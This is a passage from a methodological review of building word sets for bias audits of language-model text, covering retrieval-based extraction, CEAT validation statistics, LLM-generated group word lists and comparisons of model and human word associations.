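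In *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that retrieval handles "find all" tasks poorly. They split 45 research papers into 4,755 chunks and wrote questions based on them, such as how many datasets researchers use for a given purpose. A standard RAG system with GPT-4o-mini retrieved 4.2% of the chunks that contained relevant evidence. When they added unrelated documents, bringing the total to 16,294 chunks, it retrieved 0.8%. Their own system filters chunks with keyword searches and sets aside the ones it rejects, so it can go back to them if a filter was too strict. It retained 62% of the evidence in the smaller collection and 21% in the larger one.

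A lesson with a dozen chunks is a much easier case, so losses should be smaller. But another of their results applies to a collection of any size. In the larger collection, the standard system found almost none of the evidence, yet its answers were off by only 2.3 items on average, compared with 3.2 for the more thorough system. A plausible final number is therefore poor evidence that the retrieval worked, and so is a plausible bias score.

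Retrieving more chunks helps only up to a point, because it gives the model more evidence but also more text to search through. In *LINE Conversation History Retrieval for Personal Memory RAG* (2026), a small test on chat histories, the five best matches were not enough for nine of the 17 questions that required combining information from several places. Retrieving 20 matches was enough for four of those nine. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the share of searches that found the right passage rose from 73% with two chunks to 83% with five, but answer quality peaked at three.

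Splitting the text into chunks can also separate a trait from the group it describes. Suppose a lesson introduces Aisha Mohammed as Nigerian and, a page later, describes how "she" kept going after a failed exam. The later chunk contains the trait but neither the name nor the nationality. The search may rank it low because it mentions no group. If the search returns it without the earlier chunk, GPT-4o has to drop the trait or guess whose it is, and the prompt forbids guessing. The resulting list will favour traits that appear near the group's name.

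How often this happens depends on where the program cuts the text. *Adaptive Chunking* (de Moura Júnior, Lelong and Blangero, 2026) compared nine ways of splitting 33 legal, technical and social science documents, and counted how many pronouns stayed in the same chunk as the name or noun they referred to. Chunks of five sentences kept 86.3% of these pairs together, and the best splitter, which made chunks of up to 1,100 tokens, kept 99.0%. Choosing the best splitter for each document also raised the paper's measure of how fully the retrieved passages supported the right answer, from 58% with a common default splitter to 68%.

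Another remedy is to replace pronouns with names before the search, so that "she missed her train" becomes "Alice missed her train". *From Ambiguity to Accuracy* (2025) links this step to better retrieval and answers, especially in smaller models. A bias audit should use the edited copy only to find the words and run CEAT on the original text, because pronouns carry information about gender and affect the embeddings of the words around them.

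For a short text, there is a simpler solution. Zhu and colleagues define the complete answer to a "find all" question as the union of the answers from every chunk:

$$\operatorname{Ans}(q,\mathcal C)=\bigcup_{c\in\mathcal C}\operatorname{Ans}(q,c)$$

Here $q$ is the question and $\mathcal C$ is the set of chunks. An auditor can do this directly by running the extraction prompt on each chunk and merging the lists. A lesson with 12 chunks takes 12 calls to the model, and there is no search step that could miss a relevant chunk. The model can still miss traits that appear far from the group's name, unless the chunks overlap generously or it gets the whole lesson at once.

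### How retrieved passages shape the output

Retrieved passages also influence the model's own biases. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, gave models questions from BBQ, a benchmark in which some contexts do not contain enough information for an answer. One context says that a man and a woman were late for a meeting, and the question asks which of them was the secretary, so the right answer is "unknown". Zhang and colleagues measured bias as the percentage of answers that followed the stereotype minus the percentage that went against it. They then added to each prompt ten sentences retrieved from a collection of stereotyped statements.

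On gender questions of this kind, the score rose in all 16 models they tested. It rose from 5.2 to 14.5 for GPT-3.5 and from 2.1 to 9.7 for o4-mini, a later OpenAI reasoning model. Sentences that reversed the stereotypes lowered the score in 13 of the 16 models. The effect was much weaker when the context made the answer clear.

Worked examples in the prompt did little to reduce bias. When Zhang and colleagues added four examples of unbiased answers, the bias score with stereotyped passages fell by at most about two points in three models and rose by more than ten in GPT-3.5. Having a model rewrite the passages as a neutral summary reduced the bias in all four models, but an audit can't use this method because the summary would remove the words the auditor wants to find.

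Parihar and Cheng (2026) got what looks like the opposite result in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*. When they gave Llama 3, a small open-weight model, passages retrieved from Wikipedia articles and ordinary web pages, its overall bias score fell from 2.72 to about 2.3, and its scores fell for nine of the ten types of bias they examined. When they also told the model to reason step by step before answering, the overall score rose to 3.41 with Wikipedia passages and 3.53 with web pages.

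The two retrieval results are compatible. Zhang and colleagues supplied sentences chosen for their stereotypes, whereas Parihar and Cheng supplied general text on many subjects, and in both cases the output moved towards the content of the passages. An extractor model is supposed to follow the passages, so this is harmless when they are clear. The risk is in passages that don't make clear which student has a trait. If the other retrieved chunks are full of stereotypes, the model may assign the trait to the student who fits them. Neither study tested extraction, so the size of this effect on word sets is unknown. The increase with step-by-step reasoning comes from single runs, but it is a reason to check whether an extraction prompt works better without such reasoning.

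### The test on four courses

Peng and colleagues used ten AI-written lesson scripts, many of them with demographic biases, to develop a rubric for identifying groups and traits. They then tested the method on four other texts, which is good practice because a method usually performs better on the material used to develop it. They describe the four texts as AI-generated in the results but refer to "AI-generated and human-crafted" texts in the limitations, so it is unclear whether all four were machine-written.

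Three trained annotators read each text independently, extracted the word sets according to the rubric and settled their disagreements by discussion. They could use explicit or implicit signs of a person's group, whereas GPT-4o was instructed not to infer anything. Some of the mismatches between the annotators and the model may therefore reflect this difference in instructions rather than mistakes.

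These are the CEAT scores from the two versions of the word sets:

| Text | Annotators' sets | GPT-4o's sets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course 1 | −0.1273 | −0.1014 | 0.0259 |
| Course 2 | 0.0428 | 0.0191 | −0.0237 |
| Course 3 | 0.2300 | 0.2406 | 0.0106 |
| Course 4 | −0.1664 | −0.1721 | −0.0057 |

The Pearson correlation between the two columns of scores is 0.993, and Peng and colleagues conclude that their method "reliably replicates ground-truth bias evaluations".

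Courses 1 and 4 score below zero with both versions, which is odd. The natural way to use the lists is to put the first group's traits in A and the second group's in B, so that a positive score means the first group leans towards its own traits more than the second group does. The annotators and GPT-4o both chose traits that the lesson attaches to each group, so the scores ought to be positive. Peng and colleagues may have arranged the sets differently, or the embeddings may barely capture which student has which trait. Choosing words from the same text that the test scores also causes separate problems.

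The negative scores could also be noise. If the test courses had three target words per group, as the example lesson does, a comparison of two groups uses six words. Dividing six words at random into two groups of three gives effect sizes that vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.8. Averaging over many pairs and sentences reduces this variation, but Peng and colleagues report no p-values or confidence intervals, so readers cannot tell whether any of the four scores differs from zero.

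### Correlation, agreement and shared words

A correlation from four points is very uncertain, even when it is close to 1. The usual way to compute a confidence interval is Fisher's transformation, which converts $r$ to a quantity $z$ that follows a normal curve more closely:

$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

With $r=0.993$, $z$ is 2.83. With $n=4$, the standard error of $z$ is 1, so the 95% interval is 0.87 to 4.79 for $z$, or about 0.70 to 0.9999 for $r$. This interval is rough because the method works best with larger samples. The data are consistent with a near-perfect correlation, but also with one that would be unremarkable for two word sets that share the same target words and most of the same attributes.

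Correlation also differs from agreement. It measures whether two series rise and fall together, and adding a constant to one of them does not change it. If GPT-4o's sets had scored 0.6 higher on every course, $r$ would still be 0.993, but four courses with little or no measured bias would have scores between 0.43 and 0.84. Peng and colleagues confuse the two when they write that the "highest correlation" occurred in Course 3. A single pair of numbers has no correlation, so they must mean the closest agreement, which was in Course 4.

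The scores agree well, differing by about 0.016 on average, and GPT-4o's sets don't score consistently higher or lower. Both versions put Course 3 just above 0.2, the conventional threshold for a small effect, and the other three courses below it, so an auditor would have reached the same verdict with either.

That agreement is imperfect for Course 2, whose score fell by more than half, from 0.0428 to 0.0191. The change has no practical importance because both values are negligible, but it shows that differences of this size between two lessons mean little. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the difference for a fifth course would lie between about −0.07 and 0.08 with 95% probability. An error of 0.08 would hardly matter for a text that scores 0.8, but none of the test texts scored close to that, so the method's performance on strongly biased text is still unknown.

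The method does less well on a third measure, word overlap. In the example lesson, 20 of GPT-4o's 30 attributes exactly match one of the annotators' 31, and three more are close variants, such as *practical skills* for *practicality*. For the American student, the two lists contain eight distinct attributes between them and share only three. GPT-4o left out *empathy*, *advocacy* and *leadership* and added *entrepreneurial* and *individualism*, which changes the description from someone who works to help other people to someone who works for herself. That is a considerable difference for an audit of national stereotypes, yet the cosine similarity of the lists is 0.78.

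Peng and colleagues count any similarity above 0.7 as strong, citing the 2013 paper that introduced word2vec. But a threshold cannot carry over from one embedding model to another, because the average cosine similarity of arbitrary pairs differs widely between models, as Ono, Ross and Saiki found for GloVe and GPT-2. A better baseline would be the similarity of mismatched lists, such as the annotators' German list and GPT-4o's Chinese list. All six lists consist largely of admirable qualities in students, so even mismatched ones might score fairly high. If they reached 0.75, the 0.76 for the Mexican lists would be almost no evidence that GPT-4o's list matches the annotators'.

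Peng and colleagues report only the annotators' consensus. It would also help to know how well the annotators agreed before they discussed their lists, because GPT-4o did as well as a person if two careful people share only two-thirds of their words, but not if they share nine-tenths.

Studies of related tasks suggest that a gap between models and people is likely. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had language models and skilled annotators mark passages with translation errors, propaganda techniques or faults in machine-written descriptions of data. The models agreed only moderately with the people, but they made errors at about the same rate as skilled crowd workers and cost far less. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that more recent models still agreed with people significantly less than people agreed with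 each other about the location of translation errors. Listing a student's traits may be easier than finding translation errors, but that would need to be tested.

### One student for each nationality

In the example lesson, each group consists of one fictional person. Michael Jensen is the only German, and *vocational training* is one of his traits. A test on these lists cannot show whether the writer model associates Germans with vocational training or gave one student that route only because the lesson required it. Jensen's name is also one of the three German target words, so the score partly measures how close a character's name is to his own biography.

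Gender is another confound. Carlos and Michael are men's names, and Sarah, Aisha and Priya are women's, so a difference between the Mexican and Nigerian students could come from nationality or gender. Better target words cannot solve this, because the lesson has only one Nigerian student. An auditor would need many lessons from the same writer model, with several students from each country, or new versions of the same lesson with the nationalities swapped.

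The extracted lists may be more useful than the score. A person who reads that the lesson associates the Chinese student with *discipline* and *precision*, the Nigerian student with *resilience* and the Indian-American student with *tradition* will recognise some familiar stereotypes. All of these words are complimentary, which makes the stereotypes easy to miss when reading the lesson from start to finish, and an averaged CEAT score near zero doesn't reveal them. GPT-4o's lists need to be accurate and complete enough for a reader to see the pattern and check it against the text, but they don't have to match the annotators' lists exactly.

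### Missing details and later use

Peng and colleagues refer readers to a GitHub repository for the data, annotation rules, full prompts and code, but it does not appear to be publicly accessible as of December 2026. The paper alone is not enough to repeat the study:

| Missing from the paper | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Chunk size, search query and number of chunks retrieved | They determine which passages GPT-4o sees |
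| The embedding models for the search and for CEAT | Typical cosines vary greatly between models |
| The source of the CEAT sentences and the number of draws | They determine what the score measures |
| The writer model | GPT-4o may have chosen words from its own writing |
| Results of repeated runs | The same prompt can produce different lists |
| The annotators' initial agreement | It shows how well a program could be expected to do |

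The most serious omission by Peng and colleagues is the source of their sentences. Guo and Caliskan took theirs from Reddit. If Peng and colleagues did the same, their scores describe how an embedding model represents words such as *Nigerian* and *resilience* when they are used on Reddit, and the lesson only supplied the words. If the sentences came from the lesson, the scores describe the lesson, but it can't have supplied many sentences. A phrase like *modern medical practices* may occur only once. If every word occurred only once, there would be only one possible draw, and CEAT would reduce to a single WEAT calculation on contextual embeddings.

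There appears to be no published replication comparing automatic and hand-made sets, with either GPT-4o or a newer model. The method has been used at least once more. In *Instructional Agents*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a system in which several copies of a language model play roles such as lecturer and course coordinator and write university course materials together. In a brief supplementary check, they applied the method to materials written by GPT-4o-mini. The scores were 0.0756 for racial bias, −0.0612 for gender bias and −0.1737 for other biases. None was statistically significant, and they found no evidence of notable bias.

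Yao and colleagues did not publish the word sets or compare them with hand-made ones, so their result depends on the evidence from the original four courses. For national bias, their table reports "No bias detected" in place of both the score and the p-value, and they don't explain why. The model may have found no nationalities in the slides and syllabi and had nothing to compare. A fixed word list produces a score that someone can question, but when the extractor model also decides which groups to test, a failed extraction can look the same as a finding of no bias.

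## Generating word lists from the model's memory, and what the lists leave out

Extraction finds only words that occur in the text under audit. An auditor who wants a word set for a group to use on many texts can instead ask a language model to list the words from memory. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) developed a procedure for this in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* and published their prompt and the finished lists.

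They built it for a related job, cleaning text before someone trains a language model on it. Their program counts how often the text mentions each group, deletes strongly stereotyped sentences, and rewrites others to make the counts more equal. These steps need target sets but not attribute sets, which explains several of their choices.

### From prompt to finished list

The auditor starts with a characteristic, such as religion, and the groups within it. The other inputs are the number of runs $r$, the number of words to request per run $l$, the number of candidates $k$ that a person will check, and a text collection for counting word frequencies. The procedure then has five steps:

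1. Prompt a model for $l$ words that refer to a group, with examples of good and bad answers. Repeat this $r$ times, merge the lists and remove duplicates.
2. Prompt it again for missing plurals and counterparts, such as *bride* for *groom*.
3. Count how often each word occurs in the text collection, and delete words that never occur.
4. Rank the remaining words and keep the top $k$.
5. Have a person check these against six criteria.

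Ranking the words by frequency favours those that will affect a count most, while keeping the order in which the model generated them favours those it links most readily to the group. Görge and colleagues ranked the gender words by frequency. For religion, frequency ranking put vague words at the top (*community* ranked above *protestant* for Christianity), so they switched to generation order for religion and age.

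The repeated runs are there because a model's output varies. If a word has probability $p$ of appearing in any one run, and the runs are independent, the chance that it appears at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^r$$

With 15 runs, a word that appears in a fifth of all lists has a 96% chance of appearing at least once. The chance is 54% for a word that appears in one list in 20, and 1.5% for a word that appears in one list in a thousand. Repetition therefore helps to find words the model lists occasionally, but it does little for words the model almost never lists.

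Removing duplicates also discards useful information, because a word that turned up in all 15 runs looks the same as one that turned up once. The paper does not explain how the merged list is ordered. If the runs were joined end to end, the top 100 words for a religion would come almost entirely from the first run.

### Six criteria for a word

| Criterion | A word that fails it |
|---|---|
| Refers to a group of people or a member of it | *cow* and *bull*, from an earlier gender list |
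| Correct spelling and form | *godesses* |
| Belongs to only one of the groups | *parent*, as a word for middle-aged people |
| Free of associations, stereotyped or otherwise | *nurse* for women, *peaceful* for Buddhists |
| Simple, not a label joined to a neutral word | *male developer*, which would count again as *male* |
| Not a proper name | *Markus*, which sounds Christian but may belong to anyone |

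Several of these address the causes of unstable scores that Antoniak and Mimno described, such as lists that mix in a second concept. The prompt includes most of them as rules, but its examples are less strict. It lists *monk* as a good word for Buddhists, but the reviewer later deleted it as ambiguous because Christians have monks too.

The bans on names and on associations would rule out many of the words other auditors use. The original WEAT represents men and women by first names, and the target sets that Peng and colleagues extracted include each student's full name. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) tests current models with words for marginalised identities that include *darnell jones*, *mosque* and *torah*, and even *cake* and *fries*.

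The difference in purpose explains the bans. Görge and colleagues count mentions of a group, so every word on a list has to refer to that group. If *nurse* counted as a female word, an article about male nurses would raise the total for women. In an association test, *nurse* can serve as an attribute word because the test measures its link to women. Leaving out names is also a bigger problem in an association test. A lesson may refer to its only Nigerian student by name on every page but the first, and a test without names would miss most of what the lesson says about her.

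### What two models listed

To choose a model, Görge and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3-70B for gender words, in 15 runs of 300 words for each gender. They compared the results with a list of 222 male and female word pairs published in 2018, from which their reviewer had removed 51 that broke the criteria.

| List | Distinct words | Also in the reference list | Share of the reference list |
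|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B, female | 589 | 90 | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3-70B, male | 426 | 92 | 53.8% |
| GPT-4.1, female | 1,154 | 136 | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1, male | 1,358 | 144 | 84.2% |
| GPT-4.1 after review, female | 142 | 96 | 56.1% |
| GPT-4.1 after review, male | 142 | 95 | 55.6% |

They chose GPT-4.1 for its better coverage. Part of that advantage comes from its lists being two or three times as long, since a longer list will usually include more of any reference list. Only 11% to 12% of GPT-4.1's words were in the reference list, compared with 15% to 22% of Llama's, so GPT-4.1 left more for a person to sort through. These percentages don't make Llama's lists better, because a good word can be missing from the reference list.

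The reviewer saw only the 300 pairs with the most frequent male words and the 300 with the most frequent female words. These overlapped heavily and came to 324 pairs, of which the reviewer kept 142. Coverage of the reference list fell back to about 56%, close to what Llama had reached before any review. The 40 female words lost had all passed review as part of the reference list, so either they were too rare to make the cut or the reviewer judged the same word differently on two occasions. Görge and colleagues argue that the loss is harmless because the new words in their list occur more often in the text than the reference words it missed, which is a fair defence if the list is used for counting.

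### What the reviewer removed

For religion and age, the reviewer checked 100 candidates per group.

| Group | Words kept | A word removed, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Islam | 75 | *hafiz* (a name, and no counterpart in other religions) |
| Christianity | 53 | *European* (association) |
| Judaism | 38 | *conservative* (association) |
| Hinduism | 33 | *chaturvedi* (a name) |
| Buddhism | 18 | *monk* (ambiguous) |
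| Young | 83 | *learner* (association) |
| Old | 81 | *respected* (association) |
| Middle-aged | 19 | *parent* (ambiguous) |

The list for middle-aged people is so short because English has few words that apply only to them. It has words such as *toddlers*, *teenagers* and *sophomores* for young people, and *pensioners* and *octogenarians* for old people. GPT-4.1 filled the gap with words such as *parent*, which can describe someone of 20 or 80. Even *grandparent* was too broad, since some grandparents are 40. More runs or a better model would not have helped much. Of the 19 words that remain, several are forms of *thirtysomething* or *midlevel*. Others, such as *millennial* and *boomer*, name generations and will stop fitting as those people age, and most boomers are already past middle age.

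Across the three characteristics, the reviewer judged 1,124 candidates and rejected just over half. Görge and colleagues conclude that the model saves much work but that human review is essential, and the rejection rate supports this. One member of the research team did the whole review, so there is no measure of how often a second reviewer would have disagreed. Görge and colleagues acknowledge that experts in linguistics should be more involved.

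A second reviewer would probably have disputed many entries in the printed lists. *Chaturvedi* is still on the Hindu list, along with two other surnames, *dwivedi* and *trivedi*, and the Jewish list has *cohen* and *levi*. The list for old people includes *curmudgeon*, *wrinkled* and *venerable*, which are associations by any reading of the criteria. The reviewed reference list still contains the misspelling *godesses*, which will match only text with the same mistake.

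Some of the surviving ambiguous words matter more because they are common. The list for young people includes *minor* and *primaries*, and the list for middle-aged people includes *middle*. The program splits sentences into words and looks each one up. If it works as the paper describes, it counts "minor injury" as a mention of a young person and every "Middle East" as a mention of a middle-aged person. The program found only 6,977 occurrences of words for middle-aged people in 50 million tokens of news, web pages and Wikipedia, so *middle* alone could account for a large share of them.

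### Why list length hardly changes the count

The measure that Görge and colleagues compute from the lists is the demographic representation score. It compares each group's share of all the mentions with an equal share:

$$DR=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left|\frac{n_i}{n_1+\dots+n_M}-\frac1M\right|$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of mentions of group $i$, and $M$ is the number of groups. The text contained 592,243 male words and 235,461 female ones. Men's share is 0.716 and women's is 0.284, each 0.216 away from one half, so the score is 0.216. A score of zero means the groups are mentioned equally often. The maximum is $1-1/M$, reached when one group has all the mentions. The paper gives the maximum as $1/M$, which is correct only for two groups. Its own score for five religions, 0.41, is above the 0.2 that this formula gives.

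The age lists differed greatly in length, with 83 words for the young and 19 for the middle-aged, which could distort the count. To check, the team cut every age list to its 19 most frequent words. The score changed by only 0.0083, and the young were still mentioned most, followed by the old. For gender, the score barely changed once each list had 30 words.

The reason is that a few common words supply most of the mentions, so the 60th word on a list hardly matters. The check can therefore miss wrong words that are common, because a short list keeps the most frequent words. For example, *middle* is on both versions of its list. The result also does not carry over to WEAT, which gives every word in a set the same weight, however rare it is. A list that works well for counting mentions may therefore need more pruning before use in an association test.

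### Balanced text and the models trained on it

The full program reduced the gender score from 0.216 to 0.080. The same lists were used to choose the words to swap and to measure the result, so some improvement was guaranteed. The harder test was whether models trained on the edited text became less biased.

Görge and colleagues further trained three open-weight models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on two edited versions of the text. They also trained copies on the original text, a comparison that they say many earlier studies left out. On RedditBias, a benchmark on which scores nearer zero are better, the largest model scored −4.75 before further training, −1.41 and −1.55 after training on the edited versions, and −1.16 after training on the original. The original text therefore improved the score more than either edited version did. Results on the other benchmarks were mixed.

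In a simpler test, the models completed sentences such as "The nurse is a". For stereotypically male jobs, the largest model's imbalance fell from 0.29 to 0.03 with the more careful of the two edits. For stereotypically female jobs it rose slightly, from 0.21 to 0.24, and in the two smaller models it rose much more. The edits only changed male mentions to female ones, so the models learned to mention women more often everywhere.

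This is a reason not to treat a better score on a text as evidence about a model trained on it. It doesn't count against the word lists, because one-sided editing would have failed even with perfect lists.

### Offensive words

Word lists also determine which sentences the program examines for stereotypes, since it skips any sentence without a listed word. Görge and colleagues note that it will miss a disparaging sentence about women drivers if the sentence refers to them only by an insult that isn't on the list. The program is most likely to miss the most hostile sentences, because they are the most likely to use such words.

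A model's training is one possible cause of the gap. Developers train models to avoid offensive language, and this also affects tasks where nobody asked for politeness. Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025), in *What's Taboo for You?*, collected 599 slurs, insults and slang terms from specialised dictionaries and found 23,347 web sentences that used them. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, paraphrase each sentence three times, with no instruction about tone. Ten linguists rated a sample of originals and paraphrases, without knowing which was which, on a scale from 1 (formal) to 4 (taboo).

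| Rating of the original | Average change in the paraphrase |
|---|---|
| Formal or polite | +0.16 |
| Informal | −0.38 |
| Derogatory | −0.87 |
| Taboo | −1.70 |

Some of the drop among sentences rated 4 is unavoidable, because 4 is the top of the scale and random variation in the ratings can only lower them. Formal sentences, at the bottom of the scale, can only rise, but they rose by just 0.16, so random variation probably explains little of the 1.70 drop. In one example, a homophobic slur used to address someone became *individual* in two of the paraphrases and disappeared from the third.

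GPT-4o-mini refused outright to paraphrase in only 232 of 70,041 cases (0.3%). An auditor would notice a refusal but might not notice that slurs were missing from a list. Paraphrasing is a different task from listing words, and a direct request for slurs might well produce more refusals and less softening. Softening is also a risk when a model extracts words from a text, because changing a word before listing it alters the evidence.

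Several overlapping causes keep slurs and insults out of the lists from GPT-4.1. The prompt described the model as "neutral and inclusive" and included an instruction to avoid stereotyped associations, which most slurs carry. The gender list consists of pairs, so it excludes insults for women that have no male equivalent. The lists still include some pejorative words, among them *crone*, *geezer* and *yid*. Readers can't tell from the published lists alone how many words are missing because of the model's training.

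Dictionaries are a better source for this vocabulary. *Explain the Flag* (2026) describes lists of derogatory group terms in English, French and Greek, built from Wiktionary entries with labels such as "derogatory" or "offensive". The first search returned 11,310 English terms, 3,749 French and 965 Greek. The team then removed terms that do not in themselves demean a group, and tagged the rest by the kind of group they target. People checked the whole Greek list but only a tenth of the English and French ones. Most of the English entries therefore depend on the judgement of Wiktionary's volunteers, but an auditor can look up where each word came from.

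Some words need more than a label because the people they target have reclaimed them. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) examined the words that models use to explain why a slur is derogatory or reclaimed. For one homophobic slur, models used specific terms such as *sexualization* to explain derogatory uses, but relied on general ones such as *identity* and *relationships* to explain reclaimed uses. The paper concludes that models have a rich vocabulary for what a slur does to its target and a "considerably thinner one" for what a community does with it. If the same holds for word lists, a model asked for words about such a community may produce words that reflect how outsiders see it.

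### Fewer different words than people give

Attribute sets raise another difficulty. The words that refer to Hindus are fairly fixed, but the words for a trait such as *leadership* depend on what comes to mind, which differs from person to person. Research on free association is only indirectly relevant, because participants see a cue word and give the first word or words it brings to mind. They aren't asked for a long list or for words that fit a definition.

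The standard collection in English is the Small World of Words, with answers from about 100 people to each of 12,282 cues. Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, put each of 490 of these cues to three models 100 times, with each run standing in for a person. They repeated this at four temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks a word other than its most probable one. Near zero, the model almost never does this, and higher values make the probabilities of different words more even.

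They counted the different first answers to each cue, and also measured how typical the answers were. If $S(c,r)$ is the share of people who gave answer $r$ to cue $c$, the typicality of that answer is

$$\frac{S(c,r)-\bar S(c)}{\mathrm{SD}(c)}$$

where $\bar S(c)$ and $\mathrm{SD}(c)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the shares of all the different answers that people gave to that cue. An answer scores high if unusually many people gave it. The table shows the average number of different first answers per cue, with average typicality in brackets. People gave 38.4 different answers, with a typicality of 1.67.

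| Model | Temperature 0.3 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 (1.62) | 14.5 (1.50) | 24.6 (0.97) | 33.8 (0.63) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 (2.07) | 6.8 (1.81) | 16.5 (1.41) | 27.5 (1.00) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.1 (2.60) | 1.4 (2.56) | 1.8 (2.52) | 2.6 (2.47) |

People gave 30 different answers for *beach*, and 47% of them said *sand*. At temperature 1, Qwen produced *sand* all 100 times. Rodriguez and colleagues compare Qwen to a single, highly typical person taking the test repeatedly.

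Raising the temperature gives more variety, but the extra words are often ones that few or no people would give. At temperature 2, Mistral gives nearly as many different answers as people do, but its typicality drops to 0.63, compared with 1.67 for people. No model at any setting matched people on both measures. The study links the uniformity to size because Qwen was the largest of the three models, but each model came from a different developer, so differences in training could also explain it.

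For an auditor, running a model like Qwen 15 times could be hardly better than running it once, and agreement between runs would not be evidence that the list is complete. Görge and colleagues do not report the temperature they used to generate their lists, although it affects how many new words each run adds. The comparison is also indirect because asking for 300 words at a time forces a model past its most likely words, and in their results GPT-4.1 produced over 1,100 different words for each gender.

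Larger studies mostly agree that models give less varied answers than people. In *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms*, Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2024) gave three models nearly all the cues 100 times each, asking for three answers each time. After cleaning, the people's data contained 116,640 different answers, compared with 105,367 for Llama 3, 41,369 for Mistral and 15,275 for Claude Haiku. Once the team had removed words not in a standard dictionary database and links that occurred only once, Llama 3's network of associations had more words than the people's (38,987 to 24,308). Not every model has a small vocabulary in this task, then, but variety is useful only if the words fit, and nearly half of the words in Llama 3's network were missing from the human one. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that the temperature used in the study is unknown.

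One might hope to restore the variety by having a model answer as many different people. Xiao, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Human-likeness of LLMs in the Mental Lexicon*, tried this on a large scale. They ran 1,061,729 trials with each of two models, GPT-4o at temperature 1 and Llama 3.1-70B at 0.6. Each trial copied the age, gender, education, dialect and location of a real participant into the instructions. They measured variety as entropy:

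$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answer $i$ among all answers to a cue. If everyone gives the same answer, $H$ is 0, and if four answers are equally common, it is 2. The models' answers were still less diverse than people's, and they did not fully reproduce the differences between demographic groups. They did capture how closely words are related in meaning, so Xiao and colleagues give a mixed verdict. An auditor could reasonably expect such a model to list sensible words for *leadership*, but should not expect a persona prompt to reveal what the word brings to mind for older women in Scotland.

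Auditors sometimes want predictable words, because a list of obvious terms is easy to defend. The career words in the original WEAT, for example, are very predictable. Relying on the model's memory is a bigger problem for stereotypes that circulate mainly within one community or that only some people hold, because the first few hundred words the model generates may not include them.

Embeddings are also limited as a model of human associations. *Which Model Mimics Human Mental Lexicon Better?* (2025) compared several kinds of model with human answers and found that none reproduced them successfully. Prompted language models and static embeddings (which WEAT uses) came closer than the contextual embeddings of models like BERT (which CEAT uses).

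### Stronger feelings, and stronger stereotypes?

Models may also pick more emotional words than people do. In *The truth is no diaper*, Vintar and Javoršek (2025) chose the 20 most positive and 20 most negative cues from the Slovene version of the Small World of Words and asked three models for three associations to each. They used a Slovene lexicon to score every answer from 0 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), with 0.5 as neutral.

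| Respondent | Answers to positive cues | Answers to negative cues | Overlap with people's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.73 | 0.37 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.29 | 18.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.78 | 0.29 | 23.3% |
| GaMS-9B, a Slovene model | 0.71 | 0.25 | 14.2% |

All three models answered negative cues with more negative words than people did, but only two answered positive cues with more positive words. Two sets of human answers typically overlap by no more than 40%, so the low overlap between the models' answers and people's is less striking than it seems.

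Vintar and Javoršek suggest that the models exaggerate because they almost never answer with an opposite. People often do, and an opposite such as *life* for *death* pulls the average back towards neutral. Vintar and Javoršek also warn that 40 cues are too few for general conclusions. The comparison may also be uneven, because the paper doesn't specify whether the human averages cover every answer or only the most common ones. Including many odd personal answers would make people look more neutral.

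If the effect is real, it matters most for attribute sets that should describe a condition without judging it. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a text links one group to illness, and the model supplies *suffering* and *agony* where a person might have written *clinic* and *prescription*. The test would then partly measure whether the text describes the group in distressing terms. The original list of unpleasant words similarly mixes conditions with unpleasantness, because it includes *cancer* and *poverty*.

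The evidence that models also exaggerate stereotypes is weaker. Vintar and Javoršek cite an earlier comparison in which Mistral answered *woman* with *makeup*, *hair* and *fashion*, and *man* with *job*, *career* and *computer*, while people's answers showed only traces of these stereotypes. Abramski and colleagues tested this more systematically. They joined each cue to its answers to form a network, then simulated how activation spreads through it from words such as *feminine* and *masculine* to 25 stereotypically female and 25 stereotypically male adjectives. The effect is larger when an adjective receives more activation from words for its stereotypical gender than from words for the other gender.

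| Adjectives | People | Mistral | Llama 3 | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically female | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Stereotypically male | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.41 |

In five of the six comparisons, the model's effect is smaller than the human one, and in the sixth it is barely larger. Mistral gave the blatant answers to *woman* and *man*, yet its stereotypes look weak here. The measures differ, and a model can give a few blatant answers to two cues while showing weak links across 50 adjectives. An auditor who has a model generate attribute words for a gender test should therefore check the list for obvious stereotypes, but can't assume that it is more stereotyped than a list written by people.

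## Collecting attributes from many model outputs instead of fixing them in advance

A word list limits an audit to the traits on the list, whoever compiled it. To avoid this, some auditors choose only the groups in advance. The model under audit (the writer model) writes thousands of short texts about members of each group, and a second model (the extractor model) lists the attributes that each text gives its characters. A statistical test then identifies the attributes that occur more often with one group. The test uses counts, so it doesn't need the cosine similarities that WEAT and CEAT use. Swinger and colleagues had already used a program to search for unexpected biases, but in embeddings of names and common words.

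This design measures what a model tends to write across many outputs rather than the bias of one document, so it avoids the problem posed by the lesson with a single German student.

### From stories to associations

The method in *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations* has five main steps:

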